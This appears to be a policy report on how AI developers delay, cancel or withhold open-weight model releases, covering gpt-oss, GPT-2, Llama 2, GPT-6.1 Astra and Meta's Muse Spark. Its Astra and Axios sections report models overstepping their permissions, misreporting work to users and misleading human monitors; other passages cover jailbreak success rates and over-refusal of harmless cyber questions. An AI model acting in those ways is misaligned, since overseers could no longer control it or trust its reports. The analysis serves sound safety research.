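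If attackers can already jailbreak a closed, hosted model of equal ability easily and reliably, an open version adds less risk than it seems to. To show this, the developer would have to test the hosted model as the public can use it, with its filters and account bans in place. The capability figures for leading closed models in the official Kimi K3 assessment are not evidence of this, because the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards.

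## Delaying or cancelling a release

A developer that has doubts about its release candidate can delay the release without ruling out any other outcome. Companies also postpone models because the results are disappointing or the date is inconvenient, and they usually explain a delay in a sentence or two. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in July 2025 is probably the best-documented case of a company postponing an open-weight launch to run more safety tests, but outsiders still have to infer what OpenAI did with the time.

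### The gpt-oss timeline

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*). It would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman promised to test the model under the Preparedness Framework and to do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, 2025). OpenAI therefore knew four months before the release that it would have to consider hostile fine-tuning.

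On 10 June, Altman told people to expect the model later in the summer, giving a reason unrelated to safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a little longer. A month later he had still not explained what it was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

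Altman announced another delay on Friday 11 July, days before the planned launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long that would take. OpenAI can retire a hosted model by switching it off. Aidan Clark, who led research on the open-weight model, called it "phenomenal" but pointed out that "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

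OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks after the week it had planned.

Some people suspected a commercial motive for the delay, because Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's post, but Gizmodo (2025) found no confirmation. It also quoted a developer, Yuchen Jin, who had heard that OpenAI found a big problem just before the launch but would not describe it. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined at the launch to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models on general benchmarks. OpenAI's safety documents did compare them on biology.

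### What OpenAI did with the extra weeks

OpenAI has not said which tests it ran after 11 July, but its documents mention Kimi K2, which came out that day, so some of the work can be dated.

OpenAI could not download Kimi K2 until Moonshot published it, so OpenAI must have compared it with gpt-oss during the delay. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out during the process. This work assessed how dangerous other companies' models were and gave OpenAI no new information about gpt-oss itself.

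Wallace and colleagues note that SecureBio had already tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss by the time Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI had therefore apparently trained at least one dangerous version of the model, and had outside test results on it, before Altman's post.

METR's review is harder to date. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for acting on recommendations. If that period began on 11 July, it ended on 31 July, shortly before the release, so OpenAI may have set the limit to fit the delay. But METR reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' recommendations, and SecureBio already had a fine-tuned gpt-oss by 11 July. Either METR gave its advice before the delay, or OpenAI fine-tuned the model more than once, which it may well have done.

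On the reviewers' advice, OpenAI replaced an outdated virology test, reran o3 on ProtocolQA while blocking websites that might contain the answers, and added TroubleshootingBench. Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols for TroubleshootingBench before OpenAI and the experts chose the final set. That would be a lot to organise in three weeks, so OpenAI may have started earlier.

OpenAI did not do all of the suggested work. It put off estimating how much a poorly funded attacker would have to spend on fine-tuning. It also ruled broader changes to its criteria for High out of scope for this release, so the delay did not give METR a chance to reopen those criteria.

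### Did the tests change the model?

The recommendations that OpenAI says it adopted improved the tests, the private fine-tuned copies and the published explanations, but none changed the model that people downloaded. According to METR, an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers invited suggestions on mitigations, but OpenAI later narrowed the scope to elicitation and testing. METR suggested one mitigation anyway, marked it low priority, and does not count it among the recommendations OpenAI implemented.

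OpenAI kept working on the weights after some of the tests. Wallace and colleagues say that the near-final version in the fine-tuning study and the released version have similar capabilities, but they do not explain how the two differ. OpenAI might have been doing routine finishing work, responding to a test result, or fixing the problem that Jin had heard about. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't have the 11 July version to compare with the released weights.

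The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the July delay gave OpenAI better grounds for its decision and changed the model little. That can be a good use of three weeks, but a reader who saw only Altman's post might have assumed that the delay would make the model safer.

### GPT-2 and the idea of buying time

OpenAI had delayed an open model before, and for much longer. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release of GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, an impressive ability at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, so in February 2019 it announced four sizes but published only the smallest.

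| Date (2019) | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). In May it published a collection of text from all four versions, so that researchers could train software to detect machine-written text before the larger versions were available. During the nine months it also signed agreements with four universities and research centres, giving them the larger models or a secure way to sample the models' output. The partner at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model, and the one at Cornell studied how easily its text fooled people.

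OpenAI also watched the websites and anonymous forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of actual misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's warning had prompted the discussion and that the people involved had little technical skill. They cautioned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

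Critics thought the delay achieved little. Students replicated GPT-2 twice during the nine months. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that it could. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that she did not find the staged release particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI's researchers conceded much of this, writing that they could not rely on secrecy after describing the method and releasing a small version.

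The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that OpenAI's worries were unfounded, because most of the monitoring took place while only the smaller, less useful versions were public. OpenAI had to infer from those versions whether the larger ones would cause trouble. Any release staged by model size has the same problem, since a capability that appears only in the largest model will not show up in the earlier stages.

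OpenAI could have staged gpt-oss in this way by publishing the 20-billion-parameter model first, but it released that model and the larger one on the same day. Developers today are more likely to stage access, offering a model through an API or to selected partners before publishing its weights. This lets them learn about the exact model they plan to publish, but it gives more people a chance to leak it. Stability AI staged access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

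### Llama 2 34B

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed the 34-billion-parameter version. A footnote in *Llama 2* (2023) attributes the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means having people attack a model to find its flaws.

Meta does not appear to have published the plain 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In August 2023, however, it released Code Llama, a family of programming models, and it had built the 34-billion-parameter version by training the unreleased model further on code. Most developers who wanted a model of that size could therefore get a closely related one about a month after Llama 2 came out.

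Meta kept to its launch date and left out the model it had not finished testing, which was a sensible way to keep one late result from delaying the rest of the release. Once the other versions were out and a successor was in training, the withheld model became less valuable every month, so Meta had little reason to return to it. Meta had described the model as delayed, but it never released it or announced a cancellation.

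### Delays for other reasons

Llama 4 Behemoth shows why counting unreleased open models would exaggerate how cautious developers are. Meta previewed this very large model in April 2025, when it released the smaller Scout and Maverick, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Press reports the following month said Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta does not appear to have published the weights since. If those reports are right, the delay is not evidence of how Meta treats hazard thresholds.

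The French company Mistral AI opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Mistral announced this schedule in advance, so the three-week gap was not a postponement. Hosted use during that time could still reveal problems, but it would protect people only if Mistral was watching for dangerous uses and was willing to change the release date in response to what it saw.

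Developers can also have more than one reason for delaying a release. In July 2025, OpenAI could have needed more safety tests and also welcomed the time to examine Kimi K2. A company chooses which reason to announce, so what it publishes about the extra work is better evidence of its reasons than the announcement.

### A cancellation after training: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model it had already trained. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also said the model fell short in how it reported its work to users.

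Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. A model that looks for a way round every obstacle will sometimes treat a restriction as one. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

It isn't clear what OpenAI did with the trained model. In September the decision looked like a cancellation. By 18 November OpenAI was calling it a delay while developers brought the model up to the company's internal safety standards, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI may have used the same pretrained weights to build GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI has tested, but this is a guess based on the name.

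Reusing the model would make sense, because OpenAI could keep nearly all of its original investment by training an overeager agent to stay within its permissions. A developer whose model contains too much virology knowledge has no comparably inexpensive fix.

Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some sources thought developers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Business Today's *'Stop training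 new models'* reports that the companies were considering whether to offer such models only for particular business, scientific and mathematical uses.

Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor the models in the Axios report were open-weight candidates. These cases show that a company will sometimes give up a launch after paying for the training, even when it could have monitored the model and withdrawn it later. An open-weight developer with the same test results would have more reason to stop.

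The type of danger affects how much withholding a model helps. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is true of a model that exceeds its permissions, since it can do so inside the company. If the concern is that outsiders will use the model to make a weapon, keeping the weights private removes most of the risk, provided nobody steals them and staff do not misuse them.

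### What a developer can gain by waiting

A developer can use a delay to gather more evidence, and some tests need only more computing. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Increasing OpenAI's 30 attempts per simulated network to 300 would lower that limit from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a developer with enough hardware could run them in parallel within days.

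Other tests take longer however much the developer spends. A laboratory study with novices requires recruitment, training and months of work, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks to several years. A three-week delay is therefore long enough to repeat benchmarks and correct mistakes, but too short for a study with novices, which would be the most direct test of whether a model helps them.

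More tests are useful only if the results could change the decision. OpenAI has not published its thresholds for High, so outsiders can't tell whether the July tests could have stopped the release. The announcement of a delay would be a good time to follow METR's suggestion of disclosing the thresholds before running the tests.

A delay gives outside reviewers more time with a model. OpenAI's university partners had months with GPT-2. With more time, METR could have seen results for gpt-oss itself before making its recommendations. But more time does not make reviewers independent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. For an open-weight model, the board would have to do this before the weights are released.

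Delays can help most in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the unreleased model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with the hosted model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, it gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. A developer of open weights could do the same before publishing, as Z.ai did on a smaller scale with GLM-5.3. The delay would have to be long enough for people to write and install the fixes, since attackers can use the published model against systems that haven't been updated.

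A developer should expect a short delay to help less with a biological hazard than with a cyber one, because defenders can do much less about it in a few weeks. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their screening of orders, and health agencies can review their plans, but no one can update people's immune systems the way vendors patch software.

A public warning also reaches attackers. Solaiman and colleagues report that forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 began after OpenAI's warning. A developer may therefore do better to brief defenders privately and describe the danger publicly once the main fixes are in place.

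### What waiting leaves unchanged

A model that could help someone make a pathogen before a delay can still do so afterwards, unless the developer trains its weights further or replaces them. More tests might show that the original fear was exaggerated, which would give the developer better reason to publish the weights, but they might also confirm it. The developer would then have to alter the model, keep it closed or cancel it, and would have less time left for that work.

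A delay can make a release easier to defend even if the model does not improve. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had generally beaten DeepSeek R1 on biology, but OpenAI found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 Thinking were competitive with it. Those releases let OpenAI make a stronger case in August than in early July that releasing gpt-oss would add little marginal risk.

The marginal risk of releasing the model fell during the delay because attackers had gained other models to choose from. But OpenAI could not have counted on this when it announced the delay, and a developer that planned to wait for a rival to publish first would be relying on someone else to take the risk it wanted to avoid. The help available to attackers also increased in those weeks.

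## Keeping the weights closed: Meta's Muse Spark

A developer that expects little benefit from waiting can launch the model and keep its weights private. Meta did this on 8 April 2026 with Muse Spark, a reasoning model that accepts text, images, video and audio and can use software tools. Meta offered it on its website and in the Meta AI app. Meta had built its reputation among AI developers on the downloadable Llama models, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as Meta's first AI model without open weights.

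Meta did not present this as a permanent change. On launch day Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### Wang's explanation

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, explained the decision to keep the weights closed at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him saying the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he added that a company has many ways to reduce such risks when it launches a model inside a product, but that it is "much harder to do that when you open-source the model".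 Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* reports that he named the biological findings as the direct reason for the decision, without saying what the hazards were.

Wang was describing his own decision. He led the model's development and was one of the two officials who set its risk rating, so he had good reason to prefer an explanation that sounded responsible. If he was right about the timing, though, Meta had a warning well before the final tests and could plan a closed launch.

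### The rating before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated the model "moderate or lower" for cyberattack and loss of control even before safeguards.

The "high" rating means that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack. Meta considered two kinds of disaster, one in which people with little or moderate skill obtain known weapons of low or medium impact, and one in which skilled, well-funded groups obtain weapons as dangerous as the worst known agents. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks for a third kind, new biological weapons with abilities that no existing agent has, but put off a full assessment until a later form of release required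 it.

The first three tests below measure scientific ability that is also useful for legitimate work, and the last three cover steps that could delay a real attack.

| Test | Muse Spark | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | GPT-5.4: 49.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46.9 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | GPT-5.4: 77.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89.9 |
| Using biological design software | 46.2 | GPT-5.4: 58.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 59.5 |
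| Chemical threats: acquisition, production and delivery | 66.7 | Best of three open models: 53.3 |
| Biological threats: acquisition, production and delivery | 50.0 | Best of three open models: 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | Best of three open models: 92.0 |

According to Meta, Muse Spark scored substantially above human experts in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Its ProtocolQA score is far above the expert scores that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, but the two companies may have run different versions of the test.

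One of the open models, which Meta does not name, beat Muse Spark on biological threats and equalled it on carrying out an attack. Meta could have argued that publishing the weights would add little biological risk, as Thinking Machines argued for Inkling three months later. The argument would have been weaker for chemical threats, where Muse Spark led by 13 points. Meta does not appear to have made this argument, and under its April rules the existence of a rival's model is not a reason to remove a disaster from the list.

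Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent. Muse Spark also failed all ten of the multi-step cyberattack scenarios Meta gave it.

### Why the rating covers only the hosted model

Meta approved Muse Spark for use inside Meta AI and promised further reports if it released the model in a substantially different way. It did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed a user "without access to model weights". Skipping the test complied with its framework, which requires one only when outsiders will be able to train the model. Meta's account of the launch decision describes agreement on the scope of deployment but does not mention publishing the weights. The report is consistent with Wang's explanation but does not confirm it.

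A person with a copy of the weights can try everything that a user of the hosted model can try by sending prompts, and more, such as removing refusals or adding training. If the risk of a release is that of the most dangerous attempt it allows, the published model's risk can never be lower than the hosted model's.

Publishing Muse Spark's weights would probably have been much riskier than keeping them closed, because only refusals and monitoring had lowered its risk rating, and neither is a reliable safeguard after publication. Its rating would therefore have returned to "high", or gone higher if further training in biology made the model more capable. For a model without dangerous knowledge, the two risks may be nearly equal.

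Meta did have some evidence about a modified model, because it measured underlying abilities on a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. A hobbyist could get a similar model by downloading the weights and removing the refusals. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had considered both this attacker and a stronger one who also trains the model in biology. Meta did not simulate the stronger attacker.

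### What hosting adds

Meta documented refusals better than its other safeguards. Its finished product, Meta AI, refused 98 per cent of the requests in BioTIER, well above the 80 per cent that Meta's framework gives as an example. It also refused 99.4 per cent of requests in a test on chemical agents. Meta measured the whole deployed system, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how often the bare model would refuse.

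The safeguards added around a hosted model do not always reduce misuse much. In Meta's tests of cyber misuse, attackers succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2 per cent against Meta AI, the product built on it. The share of harmless cybersecurity questions refused rose from 11.0 per cent to 30.3 per cent in the product's default mode. Meta's biological filters may have worked better, but on this evidence hosting mostly made the product less useful to security professionals.

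Patching is a stronger argument for hosting, because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Testers from outside Meta found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. It will need to keep fixing new ones. Another language model that attacked Muse Spark over several turns, adapting to its replies, got various kinds of prohibited content 44.6 per cent of the time, against 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

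A host can also watch users over time. Someone planning a biological attack might ask dozens of questions over several weeks, each of which a student could innocently ask. Meta says it has systems to deter persistent misuse and assess long-term patterns of activity. It withholds the details to avoid helping people evade these systems, and the effectiveness figures it gives for its biological safeguards are refusal rates, so readers have to take the monitoring largely on trust.

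A company that hosts its model can cut off users it identifies as dangerous. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, a critique from the Llama years, describes what happens when the weights are public. After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools, Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way to stop it. The security firm CrowdStrike suspected that an attacker had used Llama 2 in hacking a North American financial company.

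Keeping the weights closed also let Meta introduce the model gradually. Before the general launch, it gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users, with the chemical and biological safeguards already switched on. Open weights can't be limited to a small group in this way, because a single early downloader can repost the file.

Finally, a company that hosts a model decides which tools it can use. Muse Spark complied with 26 per cent of the harmful multi-step tasks in AgentHarm, a test in which models act through software tools, compared with 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta regarded most of its agentic tests as a baseline for the future, because Meta AI users could not yet connect outside tools. In June, Meta added a mode in which several agents work on a problem together and tested it separately. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded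 that the risk ratings stayed the same. If Meta had released the weights, users could have connected outside tools and built a multi-agent mode themselves on the first day.

Meta could give up some of these advantages to offer users more privacy. According to Mint, Meta said in August that it was planning a fully private mode for its personal agents, in which even Meta could not see users' information. A filter could still run in such a mode, but staff could not review weeks of conversations for signs of an attack. The hosted model would be harder to monitor for those users, which would make it somewhat more like a downloaded one.

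### The commercial explanation

Meta also had business reasons to stop giving away its best models. Llama 4 had drawn wide criticism in 2025, and two months after its launch Zuckerberg hired Wang to lead a new laboratory. Meta expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. When it launched Muse Spark, Meta was already planning to sell developers access through an API. Claw Times notes that Llama's free weights had never provided this source of income.

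Llama 4's reception is ambiguous evidence. It gave Meta a reason to change strategy, but Meta would also lose little revenue by giving away a model that few developers want. Muse Spark was not an obvious money-maker as a developer tool. According to *Life After Llama*, it led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, the uses developers were most likely to pay for.

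Both explanations could be true. On a strict reading of Meta's framework, the company should not release the weights of a model rated "high" if outsiders can remove its safeguards, so the biological finding was enough to justify keeping the weights closed. People outside Meta cannot tell whether it would have released them without that finding.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the motives:

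- **The date of the decision.** If Meta's records showed that it chose a closed launch before the first worrying biology result, Wang's explanation would look like a later justification.
- **A fine-tuning test.** If Meta had trained Muse Spark in biology and found a large increase in ability, the safety case would be stronger. The absence of a test proves little, since Meta may have thought the "high" rating had already settled the matter.
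- **Harmless models.** Meta sells a speech transcription model, Muse Voice Transcribe, at $0.18 an hour, according to Meta's developer site. Such a model can hardly help anyone make a pathogen, so if Meta keeps its weights closed, the reason must be something else.
- **Old models.** A company protecting its income would be happy to publish a model once a better one was on sale. A company worried about biology would keep the old model closed until it had dealt with the hazard, however little money the model still earned.

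### From Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Wonder

According to Mint, Zuckerberg announced a small open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's best model. He argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence and that open models prevent that. A month earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1's risk before safeguards as "high" in every category except loss of control, which it rated "moderate or lower". Unless version 1.2 was less dangerous, Meta would have to alter the weights before publishing them.

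*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.3. On 12 October Meta launched two stronger hosted models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open. According to Arab48, which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE, Meta built this model from version 1.2 with additional safety training. Zuckerberg had therefore kept his promise, but with an altered model and only when Meta was already selling a better one.

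Meta again could not rule out that Muse Wonder would reach the "high" threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and again judged the remaining risk with safeguards "moderate or lower", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said that a full safety report would follow soon. A late report inconveniences outside reviewers, but Meta can still act on what they find because it hosts the model.

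When Wang announced Muse Spark Open, he explained why Muse Wonder would stay closed. He said Meta will generally not open-source its most powerful models, for reasons of "both safety and capabilities". "Capabilities" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, which would make it almost the same reason as safety, or that Meta wants to keep its best product to itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Muse Wonder Full second on its index, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*, so Meta had more to lose by giving away its best model than it did in April.

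Constantin sees a contradiction with a podcast interview five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Zuckerberg may have meant models that the public could not use at all, and Meta did offer Muse Wonder to customers.

A more serious problem is that "most powerful" describes a model's rank among Meta's models, not how dangerous it is. When Meta launches a successor, Muse Wonder will drop in rank but be just as capable in biology. Wang's rule alone would then allow Meta to release its weights. Meta's framework should prevent this, provided the company still applies it to models that are no longer its most powerful.

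### Options between a chat app and a download

AI companies can choose among several forms of access, and Meta has used more than one for Muse Spark. In its April report, Meta described the model as available only in its own product, without an API, although The Decoder had reported at launch that selected users were getting a private API preview. By the autumn, outside developers could use the Muse Spark line through a public preview of Meta's API.

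| Form of access | What users gain | What the developer can still do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversation, with tools the developer chose | Filter, watch accounts, ban users, change the model | Little |
| Monitored API | Their own instructions and software, and automated use | Filter traffic and cut off customers | A clear view of the people using a customer's product |
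| Hosted fine-tuning | A version trained on their own data | Inspect the data, test the result and keep the weights | Confidence that the original refusals will survive |
| Vetted access | Fewer refusals, for approved defenders or researchers | Check identities, set conditions and log use | Control over what approved users do with the answers |
| Published weights | Private use and unlimited modification | Set licence terms and publish newer versions | All technical control |

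An API carries more risk than an app because customers can send thousands of automated requests and connect the model to their own tools. A customer's product may also have many users whom the developer cannot identify, so a person who splits a dangerous project among several products would be hard to notice. The developer can ask customers to pass on an anonymous identifier for each user, so it can link one person's requests without learning their name.

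Hosted fine-tuning gives businesses much of what they want from open weights. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a developer can protect the model by screening the data that customers send and by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training. Neither works reliably once the weights are public, because whoever runs the training can leave both out. Even so, researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service, so the developer should also test each customized model before the customer can use it. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't help a hospital that cannot send its records outside, or anyone who needs the model to work offline.

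Vetted access can help people whose work the safeguards obstruct. A vaccine researcher will ask many of the questions that BioTIER classifies as dangerous, and Muse Spark's near-total refusal to answer them makes it safer for the public but less useful to that researcher. A developer could offer approved laboratories a version that refuses less, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in a similar way for cyber defenders. But someone has to decide whom to approve, and a large American company will probably qualify more easily than an independent researcher in a poor country.

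*Beyond the Binary* proposes making a model more open only as its developer demonstrates that it is safe, whatever the ideological or commercial pressure. Intermediate forms of access, such as an API, would then be useful as tests as well as products. They are less useful as evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because a year of API use without incident shows how people use the model while they are monitored, but very little about what an attacker could do by retraining it in private.

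### If someone steals the weights

A thief with a copy of the weights can do everything a downloader can. If *q* is the probability that a closed model's weights leak while they still matter, then hosting the model carries about *q* times the extra risk that publication would create. At *q* = 5 per cent, hosting would avoid 95 per cent of that risk. This assumes that a thief would share the weights with everyone. A foreign intelligence service might keep them secret, so the model would have fewer but more capable users.

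Because Muse Spark rated "high", Meta had to start protecting its weights more strictly. The company says it keeps an inventory of them, scores each version by sensitivity, limits who can read or change the files and monitors for theft. It describes these measures in general terms, without saying which attackers they should withstand or whether anyone has tested them. For "critical" models, Meta promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commercial condition is odd for a model that the company believes could uniquely enable a catastrophe.

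Widening access makes theft of the weights a little easier, because more servers hold the model and more employees and business partners have access to it. Users can also copy some of a hosted model's ability without the weights, through distillation. Refusals limit this in biology, because they leave the copier without dangerous answers to train on.

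## Altering a trained model so that its weights can be released

A developer that hosts a model rated "high" may still be able to publish a changed version of it. By Wang's account, Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 because of its biology results. Meta has since released two open-weight models derived from it. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, is a small model trained using Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, is a large model that Meta built from version 1.2 of Muse Spark and trained further for safety.

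A developer can change what it publishes in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much of the dangerous ability they leave in the weights.

| Change | What the developer does | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| More refusal training | Trains the finished model on more examples of declining harmful requests | Everything the model knows |
| Removal of specific knowledge, often called unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject | Often most of the knowledge, which further training can bring back |
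| Distillation | Trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the large one | Whatever the large model passes on |
| A new pretraining run on filtered data | Starts again without the dangerous documents | General scientific and coding skill, and the ability to use documents that a user supplies |

### Muse Glimmer: a smaller copy

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta compressed to under 20 gigabytes so that it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta built it to run software agents on people's own machines and did not present it as a safer version of Muse Spark, but it is a useful case because it shows how much hazardous ability remains when a developer shrinks a model that it rated "high".

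Meta describes the training in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). A language model scores every possible next word fragment. During Muse Spark's pretraining, Meta recorded its 256 highest scores at each point in the text, and it trained Glimmer to match them for the first 95 per cent of Glimmer's own pretraining. Only the last 5 per cent used the actual next word as the target. Meta then fine-tuned Glimmer on tasks that Muse Spark had completed successfully, and had Muse Spark grade Glimmer's own attempts step by step. It removed examples that revealed which model had written them, so that Glimmer would not pick up Muse Spark's identity. Meta evidently expected unwanted traits to pass from one model to the other.

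Nothing in this process would have kept dangerous biology out. Because Meta recorded the scores on the text that Muse Spark was learning from, Glimmer was presumably trained on much the same material. Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals partly to filtering of its pretraining data, but the model still scored too high in biology for Meta to rule out a "high" rating. Meta describes filtering Glimmer's data for quality, duplicates and leaked benchmark questions, but does not mention filtering it for hazardous subjects.

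The results come from *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Unsloth's copy of Meta's model card. The table compares Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and with the much larger Kimi K3. The last two rows come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous but not dangerous in itself.

| Test (per cent correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
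|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |

Muse Spark had scored 49.7 on the virology test and 87.3 on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols. Shrinking the model lowered the virology score by about a quarter but the ProtocolQA score by only about a twelfth. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25 per cent. Glimmer scored 86.5 per cent in biology, so it still has most of the knowledge that a deliberate removal would have targeted.

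Meta argued that releasing Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it performs about as well as other models of its size and worse than larger open ones. The test results support this, since Gemma 4, which an attacker could already download, beat Glimmer on four of the six chemistry and biology tests on the card. The comparison with larger models is less reassuring, because Glimmer scored less than two points behind Kimi K3 on ProtocolQA and far more people can run Glimmer at home.

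Meta's framework did not apply to Glimmer because the model is generally weaker than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in every area. It tested chemistry and biology, and inferred the ratings for cyberattack and loss of control from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings and is broadly stronger. The model card does not mention worst-case fine-tuning, and neither does the main text of the technical report, which Meta dated 26 October, eleven weeks after the release. This matters because Meta published the full-precision weights so that people could fine-tune them. Meta could have found out whether Glimmer is a better starting point for an attacker than Gemma 4 by giving both models the same training in biology and testing them.

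### Muse Spark Open: the large model with more safety training

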